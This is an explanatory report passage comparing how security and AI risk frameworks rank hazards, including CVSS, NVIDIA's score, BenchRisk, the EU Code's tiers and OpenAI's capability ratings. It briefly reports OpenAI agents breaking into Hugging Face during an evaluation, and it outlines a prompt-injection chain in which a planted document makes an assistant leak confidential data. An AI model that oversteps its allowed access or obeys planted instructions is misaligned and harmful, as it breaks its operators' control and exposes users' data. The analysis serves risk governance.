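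SSVC resembles a risk graph without calibration. It avoids misusing numbers because it involves no arithmetic, and it outputs an instruction, which is what triage needs. But its designers chose the decision at the end of each path by judgement, and the decision tree sets no limit on how many successful attacks an organisation that follows it will suffer.

The question about exploitation is the tree's main strength for software because investigators can often answer it from evidence. It would work less well for a new AI capability, because when a developer first discovers the capability, the answer is nearly always that nobody is exploiting it, which is the least severe answer.

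### CVSS: scores from expert comparisons

The security industry's best-known score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor picks a category for each of several factors, such as whether an attacker needs physical access, whether a user has to be tricked first, and how badly the attack would compromise data. Version 4, which the international security forum FIRST published in 2023, calculates the score from these categories in an unusual way.

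The answers can combine in about 15 million ways, too many to judge individually. The designers sorted them into 270 groups of similar severity and asked experts to compare representative flaws from different groups. They used these comparisons to calculate a severity ranking of the groups. Experts then set the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical in this ranking, so that the labels would stay consistent with version 3. Finally, the designers spread the groups in each category across its score range, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for critical, and added small adjustments for differences within a group.

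Having experts compare flaws in pairs avoids multiplying ordinal ratings. It is also easier for the experts, who can decide which of two flaws is worse without estimating a frequency. The resulting order reflects their stated opinions rather than the side effects of a formula.

The scores are therefore calibrated to expert opinion. A score of 9 doesn't represent a number of attacks or an amount of damage, and it doesn't mean that a flaw is twice as bad as one scoring 4.5. If the experts shared a mistaken view of some kind of flaw, the scores reproduce it. Assessors may also disagree about which categories fit a flaw. FIRST stresses that CVSS measures severity, not risk. An organisation can't compare a score with a tolerability limit, even if the score is given to several decimal places.

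### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, uses a score that closely resembles the risk priority number. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the version that applies from August 2025. It multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, and calculates the last two by adding a pair of ratings:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

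| Factor | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1; low 2; medium 3; high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5; intermittent 1; permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5; rapid 1; instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5; hard to detect 1; latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5; uniform 1; random 2 |

The lowest score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The 324 possible combinations of ratings give only 36 different scores.

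The frequency scale severely compresses the differences between hazards. A hazard with a "very low" probability scores a quarter as much as an otherwise identical hazard with a "high" probability, although the real probabilities could differ by a factor of a million.

A more serious gap is that the severity rating does not measure how much harm the hazard causes. Suppose an attack that shuts down several hospitals has a very low probability (1), has intermittent effects and an instantaneous onset (1 + 2), and is hard to detect and random (1 + 2). It scores 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. Now suppose a shop's chatbot often misspells customers' names in its records (4). The errors are permanent but accumulate gradually (2 + 0.5), and they are easy to detect and localised (0.5 + 0.5). They score 4 × 2.5 × 1 = 10, so the misspellings rank above the attack.

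Simkin and colleagues argue that, because people perceive risks differently, comparing perceived levels across models and types of risk is more useful than finding the exact quantity of any one risk. They do not claim that the number measures an amount of risk. However, multiplying ordinal ratings makes even these comparisons unreliable.

Their template for recording an analysis includes a disinformation hazard that scores 49. Three controls reduce the score to 5. Blocking toxic prompts lowers the likelihood, limiting the request rate slows the onset, and an invisible watermark makes the output easier to detect. The published ratings can't produce 49 (the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64), so the figure may be only a placeholder.

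Controls could lower the score from 48 to 5, but they would have to achieve a lot. One way is to reduce the likelihood from high to very low, make the onset gradual instead of instantaneous, and turn a latent fault into one that is merely hard to detect. These changes divide the score by 4, 1.6 and 1.5 respectively. The factor of 4 comes only from changing the likelihood label from "high" to "very low", so it doesn't mean that harm happens a quarter as often, as it would in layer of protection analysis.

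Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, including NVIDIA, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They give the company some credit for ranking hazards systematically and for considering observability, but they find no explanation of how assessors arrive at each rating and no link to scenarios of how harm would occur. NVIDIA also doesn't justify accepting a remaining score of 5. Stelling and colleagues note that the company could easily add a maximum score, but would have to justify it, ideally by stating the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage. That would be hard with the present ratings, because hazards with the same score can differ so much in the harm they cause.

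NVIDIA also has a simpler preliminary assessment that avoids multiplication. It rates a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and takes the highest of the three. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities gets a 5 even if its intended use is harmless, and an independent committee must then approve its detailed assessment. Taking the highest rating uses only the order of the levels within each scale, though it assumes that a 4 for autonomy deserves as much scrutiny as a 4 for intended use.

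### BenchRisk

BenchRisk applies a priority score to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models on which much AI triage relies. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 countermeasures. A higher score means a benchmark's designers have removed more risk.

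Experts rate the severity of each failure mode from 0 to 1, using bands adapted from the four categories in the US military's MIL-STD-882E. The top of the scale means a complete and irreversible loss of the benchmark's usefulness. Every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1, the worst case. Each countermeasure then reduces the severity, the likelihood or both by a fraction that experts also estimate.

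For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust their models until they do well. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate restricts such access, which the experts judge to reduce the likelihood by 0.7:

risk before: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
risk after: 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24
points earned: 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56

WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and gets no points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each of five areas, such as correctness and longevity, and converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

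Multiplying these ratings is easier to defend than multiplying those in the risk priority number, because both scales have a meaningful zero and a defined maximum. If two countermeasures work independently and each halves the likelihood, a quarter of it remains. But only the ends of the severity scale are clearly defined. The bands between them refer to "minor", "moderate" and "significant" reductions in quality, so there is no basis for treating a severity of 0.8 as twice as bad as 0.4.

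The starting likelihood of 1 is an assumption, so before any countermeasures, a failure that almost never happens counts as much as an equally severe one that happens every time. A score of 100 would mean that a benchmark had removed all the listed risk, but it would not be the probability that the benchmark's results were right.

The score also depends on how finely the list divides the failures. If the maintainers split unlimited access into two entries of equal severity, AILuminate would earn 1.12 points for the same restriction. The list began with problems that the designers of AILuminate's predecessor found in their own test, and AILuminate has the highest average score, 74. McGregor and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AILuminate, acknowledge that building the list this way probably favours the benchmarks they examined first.

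In one of their two tests of the method, five of them independently judged which of the 196 countermeasures were present in BBQ, a test for social bias. All five agreed on 117, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This test did not check whether the severity and reduction figures are right.

The other test compared longevity scores with how quickly AI models had mastered seven benchmarks. Between 2019 and mid-2024, models made less progress on the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a longevity score of 52, than on any of the others. McGregor and colleagues consider seven benchmarks far too few for a conclusion. The puzzles may also have lasted because they were hard for the models of the time rather than because their designers kept them secret. In December 2024, an OpenAI model with a very large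 computing budget scored 88% on a new set of similar puzzles.

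## How AI developers and regulators classify hazards now

Developers of advanced AI mostly sort hazards by what a model can do. They describe a dangerous ability, test whether the model has it, and tie safeguards to the result. NVIDIA instead multiplies ratings to get a score from 1 to 64. Developers who follow the European Union's Code of Practice define levels of ability and also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the code gives no method for connecting the levels with the estimate.

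### Which models the EU rules cover

As a first screen, the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this a compute threshold. They consider computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk but a useful first filter, because developers can measure and forecast it early.

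The Act imposes extra duties on developers of these models, and the Code offers them one way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the Code, which appeared on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and NVIDIA are not on the Commission's list.

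The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work fits the Code.

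### Estimates and tiers under the Code

A signatory first lists the risks that its model could pose. The list always includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The signatory then writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model, analyses how harm could occur, and estimates the risk. The Code specifies only an "appropriate" number of scenarios, so one signatory may describe three kinds of cyberattack and another thirty.

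Measure 3.4 covers the estimate. It requires a probability and a severity of harm, which the developer may express as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, give three examples:

- a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a qualitative matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"
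- a quantitative matrix, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros

Koessler and colleagues would call the last example semi-quantitative.

Some of the examples commit a developer to much more specific claims than others. If it estimates a 1–5% chance of €1–10 billion in damage, the expected damage is between €10 million (1% of €1 billion) and €500 million (5% of €10 billion). A regulator could compare that range with a limit, even though its ends differ by a factor of 50. The label "moderate" can't be compared with a limit in this way, and hardly any event could prove it wrong. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" estimation methods, which might rule out using only a label where a better method exists, but Measure 3.4 does not specify which methods qualify.

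Measure 4.1 covers how developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Tiers may also refer to the model's tendencies or to risk estimates. Developers may use other criteria only for risks that tiers do not suit, and never for the four risks that are always on the list.

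Suppose a developer rates cyberattacks as "unlikely" and their severity as "high", and defines a tier that a model reaches when it can find unknown software flaws without human help. Both entries have an acceptable form, but a reader cannot tell how likely an attack becomes once a model reaches the tier. A second developer could use the same tier and write "likely", and both could release their models. In a calibrated matrix, by contrast, anyone who knows the bands and the limit can work out what colour a cell should have.

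The Code links the two measures qualitatively. Developers must take their analysis into account when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and they must justify how their tiers keep it acceptable. Neither measure requires them to volunteer a number in that justification, though the Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers, could insist that a serious justification needs one.

The developer must also show that the overall risk is acceptable. A chemical plant operator can add up the frequencies of its accident scenarios and compare the sum with a limit, but capability tiers can't be added up. If a model is just below a tier for each of cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, the developer can't tell from the tiers alone whether the combined risk is acceptable.

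### A safety margin without a size

Under Measure 4.1, developers must leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because users find better ways to run it. The tests may not have revealed everything it can do. Finally, someone may bypass the safeguards or switch them off.

Engineers usually express a margin as a factor. Wass, for example, set his target at a tenth of the British regulator's upper limit. With capability tests, a developer could apply the stronger safeguards well before a model reaches the tier. If the tier corresponds to solving half the tasks in a test, the developer might apply them at 30%. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so 45% might also satisfy it.

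Samwald and colleagues mention the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one basis for choosing the size of the margin. A developer could record how often outsiders later found abilities that its tests had missed, and how far the tests had fallen short. If a model's best score typically rose by 15 percentage points in the months after release, a margin of 5 points would be too small.

The developer records the estimate, the tiers and the margin in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office before releasing the model. The report must justify why the risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full ability. This resembles the first step of a risk graph, in which assessors imagine the plant without the safety function. A numerical comparison would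 show how much the safeguards reduce the risk, but Measure 3.4 allows the developer to describe the reduction in words, such as from "high" to "moderate".

If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then assess the risk again.

### Forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier

For each risk with tiers, the Code also requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and on forecasts produced with other developers. The developer must explain its assumptions.

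These forecasts are about the model, not harm, so they cannot replace an estimate of risk, but people can check them soon. A developer that gives a 70% chance of passing a tier within a year will know the outcome in a year, whereas it might wait decades to learn whether "once in 100 years" was right for a major attack. If ten developers each made one forecast a year for each of four risks, the AI Office would have 40 results after the first year and could start to check how well calibrated the developers' forecasts are.

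The developer also decides when its model has reached a tier. A company that had forecast this for 2028 and would prefer not to apply stronger safeguards in 2027 has two reasons to interpret its test results as showing that the model is still below the tier.

The AI Office chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the session of 17 July 2026. The AI Office presented ways to learn about risk from how people use a model after its release. The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some developers might use to justify a more capable model on the grounds that a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office insisted that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards.

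A numerical limit would not settle this question, because whether a model passes depends on the baseline. Suppose no model may raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by more than one percentage point. The chance without AI is 5%, and a competitor's model has already raised it to 8%. A new model that raises it to 8.5% passes because it adds only half a point to the present risk, even though the chance is now 3.5 points higher than it would be without AI. Ten developers could each add 0.9 points in turn, raising the chance by nine points without any of them breaking the limit. The chemical plant example has the same allocation problem, with scenarios instead of competing companies.

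### How a capability threshold differs from a matrix

The tiers in the Code follow a practice developers had already begun. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. Koessler and colleagues found that companies that had set thresholds for release had defined them by capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, maps specific capabilities to specific safety measures.

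Whoever sets a capability threshold such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems" has already judged severity, by deciding that such attacks would be bad enough to need special protection. The threshold mostly leaves out likelihood, because the test shows whether the model could do something, not how many people will try or how often they will succeed against real defences.

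In this respect the threshold is like a risk graph with a single question. It omits the questions about demand rate, exposure and avoidance. For an AI model, these would be how many attackers would try, how many have access, and whether defenders could stop them.

Leaving out these questions makes sense if nobody can answer them. A laboratory can run a cybersecurity test in days, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat it. Two experts whose estimates of the number of attackers differ by a factor of 1,000 may still agree that the model broke into the test system.

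The drawback of rating a model by its capability is that the rating doesn't change when the risk does. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model that OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated as highly severe, and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Each fix makes an attack less likely to succeed, but GPT-6 Cyber remains as capable as before and keeps its rating. OpenAI also reported more attempts to misuse AI, which make harm more likely but don't change the rating either.

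A capability threshold also classifies the model, whereas triage requires ranking the hazards. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra covered both criminals misusing the model and the model acting without permission, so it doesn't help a security team with one free week decide which of the two to work on.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's recent ratings show how a developer applies thresholds when the evidence is incomplete.

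| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Treats a model as High in biology, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | Concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September 2026 | Releases Astra as GPT-6 Astra |
| 5 November 2026 | Releases GPT-6 Cyber, also Critical, to vetted customers |

"Cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof, so the company acts unless tests show that a model has not crossed a threshold. This suits triage, where a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm. OpenAI needed more than three further weeks to confirm Astra's rating. If it had waited, it would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls during that time.

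Applying the phrase still requires an unstated judgement about probability. Experts can almost never rule anything out completely, so someone has to decide whether to act on a 2% chance that a model is Critical or only on a 20% chance. OpenAI's announcement gives no such figure. Astra turned out to be Critical, but that one case can't show that the company sets the bar in the right place, because many models would also turn out to be Critical under a rule that took effect far too late.

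A model rated Critical can still be released to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, and explains that the company significantly strengthened its protections because of the model's Critical rating. The release decision therefore depends mostly on the safeguards, but a Critical rating, unlike a safety integrity level, sets no limit on how often they may fail.

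GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating, although OpenAI offers them to very different groups of people. Astra is broadly available, so its risk depends on whether its safeguards withstand misuse attempts by many unvetted users. The risk from Cyber depends more on how well OpenAI has vetted its customers and whether anyone steals their access. These factors affect the likelihood of harm, which the rating leaves out, so OpenAI must deal with them separately.

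If Critical is the highest level, the rating also has the same weakness as a matrix with an open-ended top band, because a model ten times better at breaking into systems would get the same label. This is a practical problem under the EU Code, which makes tiers compulsory for some risks, including cyberattacks, and requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. A signatory whose model has reached its top tier must therefore define a new one.

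OpenAI had another reason to revise its system after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Judging whether the monitoring is worth that cost would require an estimate of how much harm it prevents, which a capability rating does not measure.

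### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose a quantitative basis for the thresholds. A risk threshold directly defines how much risk is too much. For example, an AI system might be required not to add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. The paper compares risk thresholds with the other two kinds of threshold.

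| Threshold | What it measures | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations used in training | Very imperfect proxy for risk | First filter |
| Capability | What the model can do | Does not measure risk itself | Main trigger for safeguards |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Estimates are highly unreliable | Help to set the capability threshold |

In other industries, companies mostly use risk thresholds directly. They estimate a project's risk, compare it with the limit, and add safety measures until the estimate is low enough. Koessler and colleagues recommend using thresholds less directly for AI. A developer or regulator first sets the risk threshold, then models how an AI system's ability could lead to harm. The model shows the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back down. The developer then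 mainly tests for that ability. US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way to determine which safety measures are adequate.

Suppose an AI model is allowed to cause at most one additional cyberattack with over €1 billion in damage every 100 years, or 0.01 a year. Suppose also that experts believe five criminal groups a year would use the model to attempt such an attack.

| What the model can do | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attacks a year without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
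|---|---|---|---|
| Explain published flaws | 0.001 | 0.005 | None |
| Find unknown flaws with an expert's guidance | 0.02 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Find and exploit unknown flaws alone | 0.2 | 1 | 99% |

The first model stays within the limit, and the second exceeds it tenfold. The capability threshold therefore belongs at the ability to find unknown flaws with guidance, and a second threshold, with stronger safeguards, at the ability to find them alone. For each new model, the developer only has to find out which row applies and does not have to estimate the number of attackers again.

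The last column would also give the safeguards a testable target. OpenAI's published refusal rate for Astra would not be enough to test that, because it counts single requests rather than whole attempts.

The example depends on the guess that there are five groups. If there were 50, even the model that explains published flaws would cause 0.05 attacks a year, five times the limit, and the most capable model would need safeguards that stop 99.9% of attempts. This is why Koessler and colleagues want a risk threshold to inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it.

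The EU Code allows this approach, because its tiers may incorporate risk estimates. A developer that followed it would supply the missing link between Measures 3.4 and 4.1, because it would estimate how much risk each tier brings and use the limit to explain why the tier is set where it is.

### The case for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds. One is that a threshold can align a company's conduct with what society cares about. Citizens may have views on how many deaths are tolerable, but they are unlikely to have views on what score in a hacking test is tolerable. Another is that a threshold helps a company spend its safety budget consistently, because a common limit makes biological and cyber hazards comparable. Without a common limit, a High rating may stand for very different amounts of risk in biology and cybersecurity.

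A risk limit fixed in advance makes sure that someone acts on the estimates. Under the Code, a developer could change an estimate from "unlikely" to "likely" without exceeding any limit. A fixed limit also makes it harder to decide, after an awkward result, that the risk was acceptable all along. Companies can still replace today's safeguards with others, as long as the risk stays below the limit.

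However, AI risk is extremely hard to estimate, for the same reasons that rule out a full calculation. AI is a general-purpose technology with good and bad uses, and a limit on harm ignores the benefits. The skill that lets GPT-6 Cyber attack Firefox also let researchers get the browser's flaws fixed. Developers would also have an incentive to make their estimates artificially low, and whoever sets the limit must make difficult value judgements.

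Even with a fixed limit, a company can lower its risk estimate, which weakens the argument that such a limit prevents self-serving reasoning. In the example above, the company could make a risk five times the limit look acceptable by assuming one criminal group a year instead of five. It has less freedom with a test result that others can reproduce, which is a good reason to let capability thresholds trigger the safeguards.

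Capability thresholds also leave room for choice. Martino Lena argues that developers take a position when they decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. Her complaint is only partly right for signatories of the Code, who must tell the AI Office how they decided to proceed, how they ran and scored their tests, and what margin they left. But the public may not see any of this, and a developer can describe a test in detail without explaining why it stopped testing when it did.

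The recommendation that risk thresholds should "inform" decisions makes them one consideration among several, so an outsider cannot tell whether they made any difference. A developer could avoid this by publishing both the capability threshold that its risk model implied and the one it adopted, and explaining any gap.

### What the guidance leaves open

Koessler and colleagues found little guidance for companies that want to set risk thresholds. NIST's framework for managing AI risk recommends that organisations define "risk tolerances" but hardly explains how. A British government paper on safety processes for advanced AI recommends risk thresholds in similarly general terms. The EU Code, which came later, is much more detailed about what developers must document, but Measures 3.4 and 4.1 do not specify how much harm is acceptable, how wide the bands of a matrix should be or what probability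 "unlikely" means.

Regulators in other industries are more specific. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, that would allow one such failure every 20 years. The British nuclear regulator uses HSE's two figures for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but applies them per plant-year. Qualitative limits, such as a rule to proceed only if the risk is "low", appear to be very uncommon in regulation, according to Koessler and colleagues. Yet a developer that describes its risk as "moderate" under Measure 3.4 could not compare it with other kinds of risk.

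Anyone writing a numerical limit for AI first has to decide which scenarios it covers. A limit on attacks by criminals doesn't cover attacks by governments or by the model itself. The level then depends on how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. A limit can also protect some people more than others. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

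Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make these choices, but suggest that companies start experimenting with risk thresholds in the meantime. Under the Code, the developer proposes its own criteria and the AI Office reviews the justification. Two developers with equally capable models can therefore accept different amounts of risk. If both describe that risk as "moderate", neither they nor the AI Office can tell which accepts more.

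## Building a calibrated scale for an AI hazard without a track record

To describe a risk more precisely than "moderate", a developer needs categories with stated ranges and a way to choose among them when the harm has never happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers both in a spreadsheet workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. The researchers adapt methods from nuclear engineering, replacing exact probabilities with broad bands. They prefer wide coverage to depth because they consider "a mediocre answer to the right question" often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

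### From a capability to a list of scenarios

Assessors consider four kinds of aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous fields, its means of acting on the world (such as internet access) and the parts of society it could harm. For each aspect, they imagine the highest level plausible for this system, keep everything else the same, and ask what harm becomes possible.

Wisakanto and colleagues look for harm from a model's success as well as from its failure. A model that plans very well might help someone attack a country's critical infrastructure, and a model that misunderstands cause and effect might give disastrous advice to the operators of a nuclear power plant. The workbook lists both as examples of the same severity level. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from success, and ordinary accuracy tests do not detect those harms.

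Assessors then write each harm as a chain of events. Suppose a company's AI assistant adds outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, the assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question, and confidential data goes to the attacker. Assessors can build the chain forwards from the capability, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree.

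A chain may continue well beyond the first victim, so the workbook lists "propagation operators", or ways a harm can spread or grow. Suppose an error in a diagnostic model causes one extra death a year in one hospital. If 500 hospitals use the same model, the error causes 500 deaths a year. If doctors also stop routinely checking the model's diagnoses, the error may go unnoticed for years. Use in 500 hospitals makes the harm 500 times as severe but hardly less likely, because all the hospitals share one error.

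### Six levels of severity

The workbook measures severity in deaths, money, lost jobs, environmental damage and several other kinds of harm. The table shows two of these scales and one reference event for each level.

| Severity | Deaths | Damage, at least | Reference event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Marginal but non-trivial | 1 to 20 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2: Tragic | 20 to 700 | $200 million | A plane crash |
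| 3: Severe | 700 to 40,000 | $7 billion | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4: Devastating | 40,000 to 3.5 million | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5: Extreme | 3.5 million to 500 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6: Globally catastrophic | Over 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The limits for deaths are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. The first three limits are 21, 21 × 34 = 714 and 21 × 34 × 55 = 39,270. The bands therefore widen as harm increases, from a factor of 20 at level 1 to more than 140 at level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because harm from AI may cascade through society. However, it makes range compression worst for the most severe harms, so a pandemic that kills 4 million people gets the same level as one that kills 400 million.

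The table also contains value judgements about how to compare different harms. At most levels, one death counts the same as $10 million in damage or 300 people out of work for at least a year. Three entries break this pattern. The damage threshold at level 6 is $400 trillion, or only $0.8 million per death, whereas the pattern would require $5,000 trillion. The other two are probably mistakes. The damage threshold at level 4 is $40 billion, or only $1 million per death, so it may be missing a zero. The workbook's threshold for lost jobs at level 5 is 15,000, although level 4 requires 12 million and the pattern would give about a billion for level 5. Such mistakes affect ratings. A loss of $100 billion is "devastating" in the printed table but would be "severe" if the threshold were $400 billion.

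A more conventional scale has tenfold bands. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one that begins with 0–10 and 11–100 deaths and could extend to 10 million. It would put accidents with 800 and 30,000 deaths two bands apart, whereas the workbook rates both as "severe".

Raman and colleagues suggest separate scales for particular sectors or kinds of harm, and do not recommend a single standard one. They note that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. The choice of measure matters too, because an organisation that counts only deaths may accept risks that it would reject if it also considered quality of life. Separate scales would each be more meaningful, but they would make it harder to compare sectors.

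### Likelihood and the final matrix

In the workbook, likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period, such as one or five years. The final matrix combines likelihood with severity to give a risk level from 0 to 9.

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
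| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Less than 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

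The workbook gives a global catastrophe at least a 6 in every row but the last. It thus avoids an awkward consequence of Cox's rules, which make the least likely hazards green however severe they are.

The risk levels do not correspond to consistent amounts of risk, however. Level 4 covers everything from a 1 in 100 chance of one death (0.01 expected deaths) to a 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths (350 expected deaths). A smaller risk can also be rated two levels above a larger one. A hazard with a 2% chance of killing two people gets a 4, while one with a 9 in a million chance of killing 30,000 people gets a 2, though it causes nearly seven times as many expected deaths. Aversion to large disasters can't explain this reversal, because it would raise the second hazard's rating.

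The likelihood scale has a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 1 in a billion has to choose between the row above the gap, which gives a 6, and the row below it, which gives a 0.

The workbook helps assessors choose a row by comparing the likelihoods to familiar events, but some of these events are in the wrong row. The chance of rolling a double six three times in succession is 1 in 46,656, yet the workbook gives this as an example of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. An assessor who relied on it would rate a hazard two bands too high. The poker examples of a straight flush and four of a kind also appear to be swapped. These mistakes are easy to correct, and the workbook is still in initial user testing.

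None of the matrix's risk levels marks a tolerability limit. Wisakanto and colleagues expect decision-makers to consider the levels alongside their own acceptance criteria and other evidence. So although assessors using the workbook choose bands with stated ranges, a developer cannot tell from the resulting number whether the risk is acceptable.

For each group of aspects, the workbook reports the highest risk level of any scenario. This prevents mild scenarios from diluting a severe one, but the result is the same for one severe scenario as for a hundred. A second output, the Tallied Risk Matrix, counts the scenarios in each cell. If it shows 30 scenarios with frequencies between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 a year, their total frequency is between 30 and 300 in a million a year. An organisation with a total limit of 100 in a million a year could then see that it might be over the limit.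 It would first have to remove duplicates, since the workbook's categories overlap and assessors might enter the same scenario under a capability and again under the part of society it harms.

A full assessment takes a lot of expert time, which Wisakanto and colleagues admit can be prohibitive for urgent decisions. The workbook has shallower versions that cover only broad groups of aspects. A developer with a few days to act would have to start with one of these.

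### Estimating likelihood step by step

The workbook's bands do not tell an assessor how likely an unprecedented event is. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend breaking the scenario into steps and multiplying their probabilities. In a simple case:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The estimate for each step can rest on different evidence. If testers get past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, that result is partial evidence for the probability that a criminal would get past it too. If tests show that the model lacks a skill the attack requires, the whole chain becomes very unlikely. Experts have to estimate the probabilities for which there is no direct evidence.

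An analyst can isolate the effect of AI by estimating every step twice, with and without the model. In the invented example below, criminals attack a power grid in winter and cause a power cut that kills between 100 and 1,000 people.

| Step | Without the model | With the model | Range with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
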